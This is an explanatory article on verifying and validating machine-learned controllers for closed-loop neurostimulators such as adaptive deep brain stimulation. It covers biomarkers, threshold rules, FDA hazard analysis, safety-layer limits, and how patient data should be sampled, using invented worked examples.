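# Validating learned neurostimulation controllers before clinical use

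## How an adaptive neurostimulator works

A neurostimulator is an implanted device that treats disease by sending small electrical pulses into the brain, the spinal cord or a nerve. Like a cardiac pacemaker, it has a sealed case that holds the battery and electronics, and a wire that carries the pulses to their target. "Brain pacemakers" for Parkinson's disease and tremor appeared in the 1980s, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since approved stimulators for epilepsy, chronic pain and depression, as Denison and Morrell recount in *Neuromodulation in 2035* (2022). Most of these devices deliver continuous stimulation, using settings chosen by a clinician until the clinician or the patient changes them.

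A person with Parkinson's disease may move well for some hours after a dose of levodopa, the standard drug, and badly as it wears off. The spinal cord shifts towards or away from an electrode when the person coughs or lies down. Adaptive stimulation, also called closed-loop stimulation, is meant to respond to such changes. The device measures a signal from the body and adjusts its own output, with no clinician present. The controller is the rule or program that turns the measured signal into a stimulation setting. In the devices now on sale, engineers wrote that rule and clinicians set its parameters. Researchers are building learned controllers, whose rule comes from fitting a model to data by machine learning. Before ordinary patients use a learned controller, it must be shown to be safe and to help them, and much of the difficulty in showing this comes from how the device works.

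### Once round the loop

The loop begins at the lead, an implanted wire that usually carries four electrode contacts. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place the lead deep in the brain, and in adaptive DBS the same lead both stimulates and records. It picks up the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of the nerve cells around the contacts. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial by academic and industry engineers and clinicians, puts this signal at about one microvolt, while the stimulation pulses are on the order of volts. The heart's electrical activity also contaminates the recording, at frequencies that overlap with the ones of interest.

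The device computes a biomarker from this recording, a measurable body signal that determines the dose. For Parkinson's disease the usual choice is beta power, the strength of brain activity at about 13 to 30 cycles per second (Hz), which tends to rise with slowness of movement. The controller compares the biomarker with a target and calculates a new setting. It could in principle change the amplitude, shape or timing of the pulses, or which contacts deliver them, but most of the rules below change only the amplitude, in milliamperes (mA). The new pulses change the tissue's activity, the lead records the changed activity, and the loop starts again. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) gives the delay round the loop as roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds for adaptive DBS.

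Engineers design every part of this loop except the tissue. The tissue's response to current varies and is not proportional to amplitude. Marks and colleagues show a curve, modelled on patients' data, in which further increases in amplitude reduce beta by less and less from about 1.75 mA. Medication, sleep and movement also raise and lower beta independently of stimulation. Beta is a reactive biomarker, meaning that stimulation changes it. Posture is a predictive biomarker, because it helps to set the dose without responding to it. One spinal cord stimulator described by Denison and Morrell uses an accelerometer to adjust the dose to posture.

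A clinician still sets the target and the amplitude limits, and reviews the device's logs. Marks and colleagues call this arrangement a human "on the loop", as opposed to one "in the loop" who makes each change by hand.

### Three devices in use

Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease works much like a thermostat. As a dose of levodopa wears off, beta power increases and the device raises the amplitude. When the next dose takes effect, beta power falls and the device lowers the amplitude. Marks and colleagues count the treatment among the FDA-approved devices in commercial use, so Lu and Miao's listing of it as investigational in the United States is out of date.

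Responsive stimulation for epilepsy delivers short bursts when the recording suggests a seizure. The RNS System, made by the US company NeuroPace and approved by the FDA in 2013, sits in the skull and records through up to two leads near the places where the patient's seizures start. It can run up to three detection tools. One of them, line length, adds up how far the recorded trace travels up and down over a short window:

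L = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|

Each x is one sample of the signal. A fast, jagged, high-amplitude trace, typical of a seizure, gives a large L. When L crosses a threshold, the device stimulates up to five times for one event, then stops until the detector resets. Denison and Morrell put total stimulation at about three minutes a day on average.

Spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain uses a signal that the stimulator itself provokes. Each sufficiently strong pulse makes nerve fibres in the cord fire together, and electrodes further along the lead record their summed response, the evoked compound action potential (ECAP). The more fibres respond, the larger the ECAP. If a cough brings the cord closer to the lead, the same current activates more fibres, and the controller has to cut the next pulse. In its simplest form the rule is

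next current = present current + k × (target ECAP − measured ECAP)

In a hypothetical example where the target is 50 microvolts, the measured signal is 80 microvolts and the gain k is 0.02 mA per microvolt, the controller makes the next pulse 0.6 mA weaker.

The device uses the ECAP to estimate how strongly it is activating the spinal cord. Marks and colleagues stress that the ECAP is not known to be a marker of pain. A steady ECAP also does not guarantee steady activation, because movement changes the cord's distance from both the recording and the stimulating contacts. Beta power is more closely related to the illness, but it is still a proxy for how the patient moves.

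### The threshold rules

The first demonstrations of adaptive DBS used a single threshold. In the version below, T is the threshold, and the clinician chooses the two amplitudes.

```
at every update:
    b = latest beta power
    if b > T:   set amplitude to A_high
    else:       set amplitude to A_low
```

Control engineers call this a "bang-bang" rule, since the output has only two levels. Actual devices ramp from one level to the other to spare the patient a jolt. The dual-threshold rule adds a middle zone in which nothing happens:

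```
at every update:
    b = latest beta power
    if b > T_high:       raise amplitude by s, never above A_max
    else if b < T_low:   lower amplitude by s, never below A_min
    else:                leave amplitude as it is
```

Suppose the thresholds are 20 and 30 in arbitrary units, the step s is 0.2 mA, the limits are 2.0 and 3.0 mA, and the device starts at 2.5 mA. For comparison, a single-threshold rule with T at 25 switches between the same two limits. Eight invented beta readings give this:

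| Update | Beta reading | Dual-threshold amplitude (mA) | Single-threshold amplitude (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 33 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 24 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 26 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 18 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 12 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

From the third reading to the fifth, beta fluctuates by a few units. The single-threshold rule lowers the amplitude by 1 mA and then restores it, while the dual-threshold rule holds it at 2.9 mA. At the sixth reading, another step would raise the amplitude to 3.1 mA, so the upper limit caps it at 3.0 mA.

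Suppose the recording fails after the eighth reading and beta reads zero. The dual-threshold amplitude drops to 2.4, then 2.2, then 2.0, and stays there, because the rule cannot distinguish low beta from a lost signal. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient with an adaptive device describes a similar problem. For some weeks, when the system failed to pick up enough beta, it kept dropping him to the lowest amplitude his clinic had allowed, a level suited to sleep. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the calculation above. Designers add fallback modes, which are predefined safe settings for when a fault appears, because of this problem.

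### What a learned controller changes

Lu and Miao distinguish decoding, which estimates the patient's state from the signal, from control, which chooses a stimulation setting for that state. A threshold rule combines the two. Machine learning can perform either task or both.

A hand-written rule usually follows one frequency band at one site, while a learned one can combine many bands, several recording sites, muscle activity and motion sensors. *Landscape and future directions of machine learning applications in closed-loop brain stimulation* (Chandrabhatla, Pomeraniec and colleagues, 2023) reviews the results so far. In an epilepsy study with ten patients, a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two classes of data, scored 0.98 at detecting seizures from several channels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The line-length method scored 0.82. In a Parkinson's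 study with eight patients, models that used features chosen for each person distinguished "on medication" from "off medication" about 80% of the time, against about 65% for models with a common set of features. Both studies tested decoding on recordings, so they do not show that patients would have been better treated.

The number of fitted parameters also grows. The dual-threshold rule has five (two thresholds, a step and two limits), and a clinician can explain what each one does. A neural network may have thousands, none of which is meaningful on its own.

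Then there is the question of what the fitting aims at. In supervised learning, people label the data, for instance as seizure or no seizure, and the program learns to reproduce the labels. Marks and colleagues point out that this suits epilepsy better than pain, where the truth is a gradient of subjective severity. In reinforcement learning there are no labels. The program tries settings, in a simulation or in a patient, and gets a score called the reward after each one. A reward for adaptive DBS might be

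reward = −(beta − target)² − c × amplitude²

where the constant c sets how heavily high amplitude counts against the program. Whatever the formula leaves out has no protection. Strong stimulation can slur a patient's speech, and a controller fitted to this reward would still score well if it brought beta to target at the cost of clear speech.

Finally, a learned controller may be locked or may keep learning in use. A locked controller keeps the parameters it had after training and gives the same output for the same input, though the stimulation still varies with the signal. A controller that keeps learning changes its parameters inside the patient, so the program running after a year may differ from the one that engineers tested. Marks and colleagues also describe a middle course, in which engineers retrain the model on an outside computer and then load the new parameters into the implant.

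### AI in implants at the end of 2026

Marks and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the devices then available had no embedded AI, and as of December 2026 no approved implant appears to have any. AI has reached clinics in software used alongside the implant. NeuroPace's *AI ECoG Assistant* (2026) is an FDA-approved program that picks out brain recordings likely to contain seizures for a clinician to review. Its makers trained it on 124,450 recordings labelled by epilepsy specialists, according to PharmaShots' *NeuroPace Receives the US FDA Approval for ECoG Assistant*. NeuroPace classes it as a workflow tool, and it does not control the stimulation. Eydis (2026), in *Biotronik Neuro debuts AI for spinal cord stimulation patients*, describes a similar tool for pain, a model that searches data from the stimulator system for patients who may need more support.

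New trials of adaptive DBS do not necessarily involve learning either. In September, the Milan company Newronika (2026) announced the first implant in ADVENT, a pivotal trial that compares adaptive with conventional stimulation. That comparison does not test whether a learned rule does better than a hand-written one.

Two research studies published in June 2026 come closer. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson’s disease* (Louie, Balakid and colleagues, 2026) reports on five patients who had trouble walking. The team recorded from the surface of the brain and from the pallidum, a deep structure involved in movement, while each patient walked. A computer then tried every frequency band between 2.5 and 50 Hz at every recording site to find the combination that best marked the swing of the leg on the opposite side of the body. The best band and site varied between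 patients, and even between the two sides of one brain. In one case the best band was 42 to 44 Hz, well outside beta. The team programmed each selected band and site into an investigational Medtronic stimulator, which switched between half and full amplitude within each step.

An investigator told NeurologyLive (2026) that the team had used machine learning to find these signals. The stimulator ran a linear discriminant classifier, which weights its inputs and compares their sum with a cut-off. This one had only one input, so it amounted to a threshold, and the researchers refined its settings by hand. It can fairly be called a very small learned controller.

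Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026), in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson’s disease*, trained much larger models. Their random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, distinguished sitting, standing and walking from recordings in the subthalamic nucleus, a common DBS target. The implant could not run these models. It could only track one manually chosen frequency band on each side of the brain and respond when the signal in that band crossed a threshold. This allowed only two states, so the team chose sitting and walking and used the decoders to help select the band. SWI swissinfo.ch's headline, *Swiss AI brain 'pacemaker' helps Parkinson's patients walk* (2026), is fair to the project as a whole, but the machine learning ran outside the implant, which used only the threshold rule.

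### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a device meets its written specifications. Validation means showing that the specified device meets its users' needs and its intended use. For the ECAP stimulator, an engineer verifies that the signal returns to target within the specified time after a simulated cough, while validation requires showing that patients' pain improves. A device can pass verification and fail validation because a steady ECAP does not guarantee pain relief. The dual-threshold rule is among the easiest controllers to verify because it has only three branches and two limits, so an engineer can feed in readings on either side of each threshold and check the outputs by hand.

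A learned rule is harder to check. Nobody wrote down the correct output for each input, so often the only check is an error rate on some set of recordings, and with dozens of inputs an engineer cannot try every combination. That error rate may not hold under other conditions. Scafa and colleagues trained decoders on 18 patients who were off both levodopa and stimulation, and these scored 66.5% on a combined measure of precision and recall. Under the patients' normal treatment, the same decoders scored 38.2%, not far above guessing among three activities, because the drug and the stimulation had changed the signal. This is worse for a controller than ordinary drift, because the controller's own output helps change its input. Separate decoders for each treatment state recovered most of the loss, but a single decoder trained on both states failed, as did decoders trained on other patients. Good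 results in one patient, in one drug state and at one amplitude are therefore weak evidence about the next patient, or about the same patient once the drug state or amplitude changes.

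## Writing the requirements and safety limits

A team cannot test the claim that a device "adapts safely" until it has written down what the device must do, for which patients and during which faults. The team starts by listing the ways the device could hurt someone. The main US reference is the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which is non-binding guidance for manufacturers. Most of its examples are machines such as ventilators, anaesthesia systems and insulin pumps. The FDA says parts of it may apply to implanted neurostimulators, but years of continuous use raise further issues that the guidance does not cover.

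### From hazards to requirements

The FDA groups hazards by whether they come from the patient, the device or the way people use it.

Patient-related hazards arise from the body's response to treatment. An amplitude that suits one person may be too strong for another, and a person's response can change with the time of day, other drugs or the progress of the disease. Manufacturers should also record where the device departs from ordinary care. The FDA gives the example of a device that follows a single measurement where clinicians would assess the whole patient. Adaptive DBS closely fits this example because its controller has only a beta reading, while a neurologist watches the patient walk and listens to them speak.

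Device hazards include noise in the recording, delays, security flaws and stimulation that differs from what the controller set. A sensor accurate enough for a bedside display may not be accurate enough for closed-loop control, where the device acts on readings without anyone checking them first.

Use-related hazards depend on who operates the device and what they believe it is doing. A patient may not notice that the controller has stopped, and a clinician may come to trust automatic control too much. These errors are hard to predict, so the FDA recommends that clinical studies record what users do when faults occur.

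For each hazard, the team writes down the situation, the harm that could follow and the measure that reduces the risk. The team then turns the measure into a requirement with a number in it. The table shows this for an invented DBS controller, which is also the example below. The controller sets a new amplitude between 2.0 and 3.0 mA every five seconds, aiming for a constant beta level of 25 units.

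| Hazard | Possible harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Patient: levodopa wears off and beta rises | Slowness returns | Beta is within 3 units of target after 90 seconds |
| Patient: strong current spreads to neighbouring fibres | Slurred speech | Amplitude never exceeds the clinician's limit, whatever the learned controller's output |
| Device: heartbeat contaminates the recording | Unnecessary stimulation | Adding a recorded heart signal to the input changes the amplitude by at most 0.2 mA |
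| Device: the recording fails | Long spell at too low an amplitude | The device enters its fallback mode within 30 seconds |
| Use: the patient does not know which mode is on | Patient mistakes a device fault for worsening disease | At least 19 of 20 patients name the current mode correctly from the handset |

These requirements are useful because a device can fail any of them. They also have to hold in both typical and bad conditions, and across all combinations of settings a clinician can adjust.

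In the guidance, the FDA gives no detailed advice on machine learning and suggests that makers of learned controllers discuss their test plans with the agency. It does ask them to describe the model, the training process and how they split the data between training and testing, and to explain why the patients in those data represent the people who will use the device.

### Four response figures

Engineers often test a control loop by changing its target abruptly and recording the result, called a step response. The standard definitions come from the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), which covers closed-loop medical controllers, whether they use neural networks or simpler rules.

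Suppose that beta in a simulated patient is steady at 40 units when an engineer changes the target to 25. The readings are invented.

| Seconds | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 40 | 36 | 31 | 27 | 24 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 26.3 | 26 | 26 |

Beta ends at 26, so it has changed by 14 units.

| Figure | Definition | Requirement | Result |
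|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Time to cover a stated share, usually 90%, of the way to the final steady value | At most 40 s | 30 s |
| Settling time | Time until the signal stays within a stated tolerance of the final value (here 1 unit) | At most 90 s | 60 s |
| Relative overshoot | Furthest swing past the final value, divided by the total change | At most 15% | 2 ÷ 14 = 14% |
| Steady-state deviation | Gap between the final value and the target | At most 2 units | 1 unit |

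A signal has settled only once it stays within a set tolerance of its final value, according to *settling time* (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical terms. Beta is within one unit of its final value at 30 seconds but then swings out again, so it has not yet settled to within that tolerance. Lecture notes from Portland State University use a tolerance of 2% or 5%, but beta is so noisy that a team would probably need a wider band or an average over many repeats.

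The numerical limits should come from measurements of the patient. Marks and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly a cough changes the distance between the lead and the spinal cord, then designing the stimulator to respond in time. Without such data, designers should assume the worst case. Marks and colleagues also point out that stimulation during a cough may exceed the level a patient could tolerate continuously without causing discomfort, provided the loop corrects it quickly. An overshoot requirement should therefore limit duration as well as size.

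Levodopa wears off over many minutes, so a 40-second response is fast enough for the DBS controller, and a much faster one could do worse. *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology* reports that beta returned to baseline after stimulation stopped, taking 13 seconds in 60% of patients. A controller that updates every five seconds would change the amplitude twice more before one change had taken full effect, and could easily overshoot. According to the Portland State University notes, a faster response typically brings more overshoot and less stability.

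### Beta and the ECAP as proxies

A controller could meet all four requirements and leave the patient no better, because every figure in them is about beta. The FDA illustrates a related problem with oxygen treatment for newborns. The device is meant to control oxygen in the arteries but can only measure it through the skin, so the maker has to establish how much the skin measurement differs from the arterial level across the intended patients. Beta has a further problem, because even a perfect measurement of it would not measure slowness.

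Group-level evidence for using beta power as a guide is fairly good. In *Subthalamic beta bursts correlate with dopamine-dependent motor symptoms in 106 Parkinson's patients*, power in the lower part of the beta band correlated with motor impairment when patients were off medication, and larger falls in beta on medication went with greater relief. These results don't establish what level is right for one person, or whether a fall caused by stimulation means the same as a fall caused by a drug.

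Beta is also more than a sign of disease. *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation* examined patients' decision threshold, meaning how much evidence they gathered before making a choice. With stimulation off, beta in roughly the half-second after a cue tracked adjustments in that threshold. Both continuous and adaptive stimulation abolished the relationship. This is a reason to doubt that less beta is always better, though it does not show that the patients' decisions got worse.

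A learned controller can widen the gap between the proxy and the patient's condition, because training optimizes whatever the reward contains. Suppose the reward is −(beta − target)² − c × amplitude², where c sets the penalty on strong stimulation and the target is 25. An invented patient responds to three settings as follows.

| Amplitude (mA) | Beta | Patient | Reward, c = 1 | Reward, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
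| 2.0 | 28 | Moves slowly | −13.0 | −21.0 |
| 2.4 | 27 | Moves and speaks well | −9.8 | −21.3 |
| 2.9 | 25 | Slurs speech | −8.4 | −25.2 |

Training favours the setting that slurs the patient's speech when c is 1, and the one that leaves the patient moving slowly when c is 3. The good setting scores highest only when c is between about 1.5 and 2.8, and the engineer can't tell this from the formula alone.

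Recent research controllers use scores of this kind. *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Gupta, Carter and colleagues, 2026) adjusts frequency and amplitude with a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and increasingly repeats those that have scored well. In a computational model of the brain circuit, the algorithm suppressed beta better than deep reinforcement learning and used less power. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) describes a controller whose objective penalizes stimulation current. These are reasonable engineering goals, since a lower current saves battery. But a simulated circuit does not produce speech, so a good score in the model cannot rule out slurred speech.

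Exploration is itself a hazard, because a controller that learns by trying out settings in a patient will sometimes choose a bad one. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) lists unstable exploration among the weaknesses of existing methods.

Stimulation amplitude can also alter the signal that a controller reads. In eight patients, Scafa and colleagues found that stronger stimulation progressively reduced power in the gamma band, which is faster than beta, during both sitting and walking. If a controller treated low gamma power as a sign of sitting, its own increase in amplitude could cause it to misclassify a walking patient as seated. A sensible requirement would therefore be a minimum decoding accuracy at every permitted amplitude.

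The gap is even wider for the ECAP, which does not measure pain. Marks and colleagues note that some patients get good pain relief from stimulation too weak to produce a consistent ECAP. A learned controller that scored settings by the ECAP would count these as failures.

### When more stimulation raises beta

Threshold rules rely on the assumption that more stimulation reduces beta. Afshar, Khambhati and colleagues (2013), in *A translational platform for prototyping closed-loop neuromodulation systems*, found an exception in one awake sheep. They stimulated its hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and in some epilepsies, and recorded from contacts on either side of the stimulating one. As they raised the amplitude, beta first fell and then rose. After-discharges, which are bursts of seizure-like activity, did not occur below 1.5 volts, occurred occasionally between 1.5 and 1.7 volts,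 and always occurred above 1.7 volts. Beta was about 2.7 microvolts at rest, 1.5 when suppressed and 30 during an after-discharge.

A threshold rule would be dangerous here because it would respond to the surge in beta by raising the stimulation amplitude further, even though raising the amplitude had caused the surge.

The sheep's controller had a separate detector for after-discharges. When it detected one, the device stopped stimulating, lowered the amplitude by 0.1 volts and set a new ceiling. It raised the amplitude by only 0.05 volts at a time. In a small test of an earlier version (12 trials over 15 months), stimulation led to sustained after-discharges about half the time without the detector and never with it. But in the sample run of the final version, the amplitude dropped from 1.7 to 1.6 volts after one discharge, then climbed back to 1.7 and set off another. The algorithm found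 the amplitude limit by exceeding it, which is hard to justify in a patient.

Marks and colleagues present the hippocampal result as if it came from Parkinson's disease, which overstates its relevance. The human evidence is thin. *Suppression and Rebound of Pallidal Beta Power* describes one participant with a lead in the pallidum. Beta fell as the amplitude rose, but above 4.0 mA beta increased and the participant's slowness got worse. On the better of two contacts, beta followed the symptom closely, with a correlation of 0.84 across amplitudes, but on the other it did not correlate with improvement at all. So beta was a good proxy on the better contact, but the assumption about dose failed because more stimulation did not always help.

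In *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology*, by contrast, beta decreased with each step up in amplitude in every patient. The researchers stopped at each person's side-effect threshold, so fewer patients contributed data at higher amplitudes, and they would have missed any reversal above those thresholds. *In silico model of basal ganglia deep brain stimulation in Parkinson’s disease* also found an effect of pulse timing. In its simulations, evenly spaced pulses suppressed beta, while randomly timed pulses with the same average spacing increased it, more so at higher intensity. A learned controller that controls pulse timing could therefore reach settings where extra stimulation does harm.

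It is unclear how common such reversals are in patients. The cautious response is to set the ceiling no higher than the largest amplitude a clinician has tested in the patient with the same contact and pulse pattern. Marks and colleagues suggest finding the dose at which symptoms start to improve and the dose at which side effects begin, and keeping stimulation between the two.

### Keeping the learned part behind a safety layer

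Engineers can enforce those bounds without trusting the learned controller. Marks and colleagues recommend separating the "intelligence layer", which chooses the stimulation, from a safety layer that limits amplitude, checks signals and handles faults. Afshar and colleagues took a similar approach in 2013. Their system let researchers test new control rules on an external computer, but the rules could only choose settings within boundaries fixed in advance. If a rule behaved unexpectedly, the implant returned to a safe preset.

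The FDA suggests limits on the level of the therapy, its rate of change and its total over time. Electrical stimulation needs another one, on charge density, because too much charge through a small contact can damage tissue:

charge density = amplitude × pulse width ÷ contact area

An amplitude cap limits charge density only if pulse width and contact area are also fixed or bounded. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* gives a cap of 250 microamperes, partly to guard against excessive charge density.

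The invented controller has the following limits, none of which is a clinical recommendation:

- Amplitude stays between 2.0 and 3.0 mA.
- It rises by at most 0.2 mA and falls by at most 0.4 mA per update.
- Charge density stays at or below 4.0 microcoulombs per square centimetre.
- The 24-hour total stays below 60 mA-hours, an average of 2.5 mA.

The exit criteria end automatic control if the beta reading is missing or implausible for 30 seconds, the impedance is outside its usual range (a possible sign of trouble with the lead), the learned controller produces no output, or the 24-hour total exceeds the limit. The entrance criteria require ten minutes without any of these problems. In fallback mode the device delivers continuous stimulation at 2.4 mA, a level the clinic has already tested.

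```
every 5 seconds:
    if any exit criterion holds:
        mode = FALLBACK; log the reason; alert the user
    else if all entrance criteria hold:
        mode = AUTOMATIC

    if mode is AUTOMATIC:  a = learned controller's output
    else:                  a = 2.4

    a = max(a, 2.0)                               # lower bound
    a = max(a, previous - 0.4)                    # limit on falling
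    a = min(a, 3.0)                               # upper bound
    a = min(a, 4.0 * contact area / pulse width)  # charge density
    a = min(a, previous + 0.2)                    # limit on rising
    deliver a; update the 24-hour total
```

Suppose the amplitude is 2.2 mA, the pulse width is 90 microseconds and the contact area is 0.06 square centimetres. The beta reading is 48, which is high but plausible. The learned controller's training data included few such readings, and it outputs 4.5 mA.

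| Step | Amplitude (mA) |
|---|---|
| Learned controller's output | 4.5 |
| Lower bound of 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Limit on falling (not below 1.8) | 4.5 |
| Upper bound of 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Charge density: 4.0 × 0.06 ÷ 90 microseconds | 2.67 |
| Limit on rising (not above 2.4) | 2.4 |

If a patient is receiving 2.4 mA and the learned controller keeps repeating its output, the amplitude reaches its ceiling of 2.67 mA in ten seconds. The cumulative limit takes much longer to act. If the patient received 52 mA-hours spread evenly over the previous 24 hours, the 24-hour total rises by half a mA-hour every hour, so a stuck controller could hold the ceiling for 16 hours before the device switches to fallback. For this reason, the FDA also suggests telling the user when output stays at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. Thirty minutes might be a reasonable delay for that alert.

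The layer is easy to verify. In steps of 0.1 mA, outputs from 0 to 10 mA and previous amplitudes from 0 to 3 mA make 3,131 combinations, and a computer can test all of them for each pulse width. The result holds for any learned controller, including one retrained later. This testing is especially useful because IEC's updated standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), warns that classical software validation can be insufficient for closed-loop controllers.

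The RNS System for epilepsy has limits of this kind in everyday use, such as a cap of five therapies per detected event. Each therapy is one or two bursts of pulses, according to Marks and colleagues, so a detector stuck in the "on" state can cause at most ten bursts. A detector that flickers on and off would restart the count each time, but the device also has a daily episode limit that the clinician sets.

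After a serious internal error or interference from electrosurgery, the RNS System suspends therapy until a clinician reprograms it. In the DBS example, Marks and colleagues instead describe a return to continuous stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The difference makes sense because a person with Parkinson's would soon feel the loss of stimulation, whereas the RNS System, which treats epilepsy, stimulates for only a few minutes a day. Designers must also decide how a device returns to automatic control. The FDA recommends asking the user what therapy they gave in the meantime, so that it still counts toward the limits.

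### What the limits miss

Some harmful patterns satisfy every limit. The invented controller could step through 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.2 mA, repeating the cycle every 25 seconds, or about 3,450 times a day. The average is 2.28 mA, so even the 24-hour total stays within bounds. A patient would probably find this unpleasant. A check on the number of reversals per hour would catch the pattern, but only if someone had anticipated it when writing the limits.

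The FDA warns that a device may hide a patient's decline by changing the therapy to keep a measurement stable. If the amplitude needed to hold beta at 25 rose from 2.2 to 2.6 mA over three months, the beta record would still look flat. The clinician therefore needs to see the dose as well as the measurement.

Long under-treatment is the hardest case for the safety layer, which mostly guards against too much stimulation. The algorithm applies the ceilings last so that the lower amplitude prevails in any conflict. The minimum, 2.0 mA, is a legitimate output while levodopa is working or the patient is asleep, so a learned controller could stay there for weeks without triggering an alarm. The reward with c at 3 would produce such a controller. A hand-written rule caused a similar problem for the adaptive DBS patient whose device kept dropping him to a sleep-level amplitude.

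A minimum daily dose would not solve the problem. Suppose a patient needs 2.4 mA for 16 waking hours and 2.0 mA for 8 hours of sleep, a total of 54.4 mA-hours. A faulty controller that gave 2.0 mA by day and 2.6 mA at night would deliver nearly the same total, 52.8 mA-hours. This error is plausible because sleep spindles, short bursts of brain activity during sleep, can confound beta readings, as Marks and colleagues note.

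The team cannot use beta to check this either, because the controller may be misreading it. The team needs a measure from outside the loop, such as a symptom diary or a wrist movement sensor, and a requirement based on that measure. For the invented device, the measure might be on-time, the hours a day in which symptoms are well controlled. The requirement might be that on-time, averaged over two weeks, falls no more than half an hour below the patient's on-time on continuous stimulation. If it falls further, the clinic switches the patient back to continuous stimulation.

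## Sampling the range of patients and daily conditions

A test result applies only to patients and conditions like those in the test data. Suppose the hypothetical DBS controller holds beta within 3 units of target in ten patients who sit in a clinic after their morning levodopa. This is weak evidence of how it would perform in an eleventh patient, or in the same ten while they sleep. Before collecting data, a team has to list the differences among patients and conditions that could change the controller's behaviour and decide which the data must include.

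### Differences between patients

Patients with the same diagnosis can need opposite responses to the same signal. Some people with Parkinson's disease are mainly slow and stiff, while others mainly shake. *Multitarget brain implants enable generalized decoding of Parkinson's disease symptoms* (Merk, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that beta activity can fall as tremor gets worse. A controller that raises and lowers stimulation with beta would then reduce it just when the patient needed more.

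Anatomy and lead position also matter. *DIVER-1* lists electrode layout, brain coverage and recording conditions among the things that vary between patients and hospitals. In *Decoding pre-movement neural activity from thalamic LFPs for adaptive neurostimulation*, a study of 11 tremor patients, decoders fitted to one patient consistently did better than decoders shared between patients, probably because lead placement and functional anatomy differed.

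Patients also differ in how beta responds to stimulation. Marks and colleagues separate these differences into offset (where the response curve sits), gain (how much the biomarker changes per step in amplitude) and noise. If 0.2 mA lowers beta by 3 units in one patient and by 1 unit in another, a controller tuned on the first will correct beta more slowly in the second.

Entry criteria often exclude patients with other illnesses. Merk and colleagues excluded people with significant cognitive impairment or an untreated mood disorder. Research groups have good reasons to do this, but their results then don't cover patients with dementia, who may be the least able to report a fault.

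### How many patients have a usable signal

ADAPT-PD is a trial of adaptive DBS at ten centres in the United States, Canada and Europe. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes its recordings from 68 people with Parkinson's disease who already had leads on both sides of the brain.

At the enrolment visit, clinicians switched off stimulation, waited about 15 minutes and recorded through the leads while the patient was on medication. At a later visit, they repeated the procedure with the patient off medication. A signal counted as usable if it had a peak of at least 1.2 microvolts between 8 and 30 Hz on at least one side. This range includes the alpha band, at about 8 to 12 Hz, so some of the signals counted as usable beta are alpha.

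| Group | Patients with a usable peak | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All enrolled | 57 of 68 | 84% |
| Recorded on medication | 56 of 66 | 85% |
| Recorded off medication | 54 of 59 | 92% |
| Leads in the subthalamic nucleus | 40 of 51 | 78% |
| Leads in the pallidum | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| On medication, peaks found by software | 45 of 63 | 71% |

The first figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 91%. It is probably too high, because some physicians had checked for a peak before enrolling the patient. The on- and off-medication figures don't cover the same set of patients, since nine left before the second recording. Even a result of 17 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate of about 80%.

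Peak frequency also differed by target. Off medication, 59% of the pallidal peaks were in the alpha band, compared with 20% of the subthalamic peaks. A controller trained only on subthalamic recordings could monitor the wrong frequency band in the pallidum.

Eleven patients had no usable peak. Six had artefacts in the recording, four had a peak that was too weak or outside the window, and one left before giving any data. A team that drops such patients should still count them. If a controller worked in 50 of the 57 patients with a usable peak, its success rate would be 88% in that group but 74% among all 68 who enrolled.

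A beta peak must also follow the patient's symptoms, which is a harder condition to meet. Merk and colleagues compared beta with slowness scores from a wrist sensor in 16 patients at home. Of 30 recorded hemispheres, four had no distinct beta peak, and another eight had a peak but showed no positive relationship between beta and slowness. Beta would have been a poor guide to slowness in these 12 hemispheres.

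### Changes within one patient

Levodopa changes the signal gradually over the hour after a dose. Scafa and colleagues recorded patients at 15, 30 and 45 minutes. They found that levodopa strengthened the effect of walking on fast brain rhythms, while stimulation weakened it. To switch between their separate decoders, they trained a classifier to recognise the drug state. It scored 69.5% off levodopa and 75.4% on it, so it would often have picked the wrong decoder. Test recordings therefore need to include the transition as well as the on and off states.

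Beta power also tends to fall at night. *Diurnal modulation of subthalamic beta oscillatory power in Parkinson’s disease patients* warns that this may reduce adaptive stimulation to a suboptimal level. Daytime clinic recordings would not show this problem.

A learned controller may use the time of day to estimate symptoms. In Merk and colleagues' decoders, the hour was the most influential input for every symptom. Removing it lowered the correlation with slowness only from 0.61 to 0.57, so the decoders did not depend on it heavily. But a decoder that uses the hour could learn a typical patient's routine, so the team should test it on someone who works nights.

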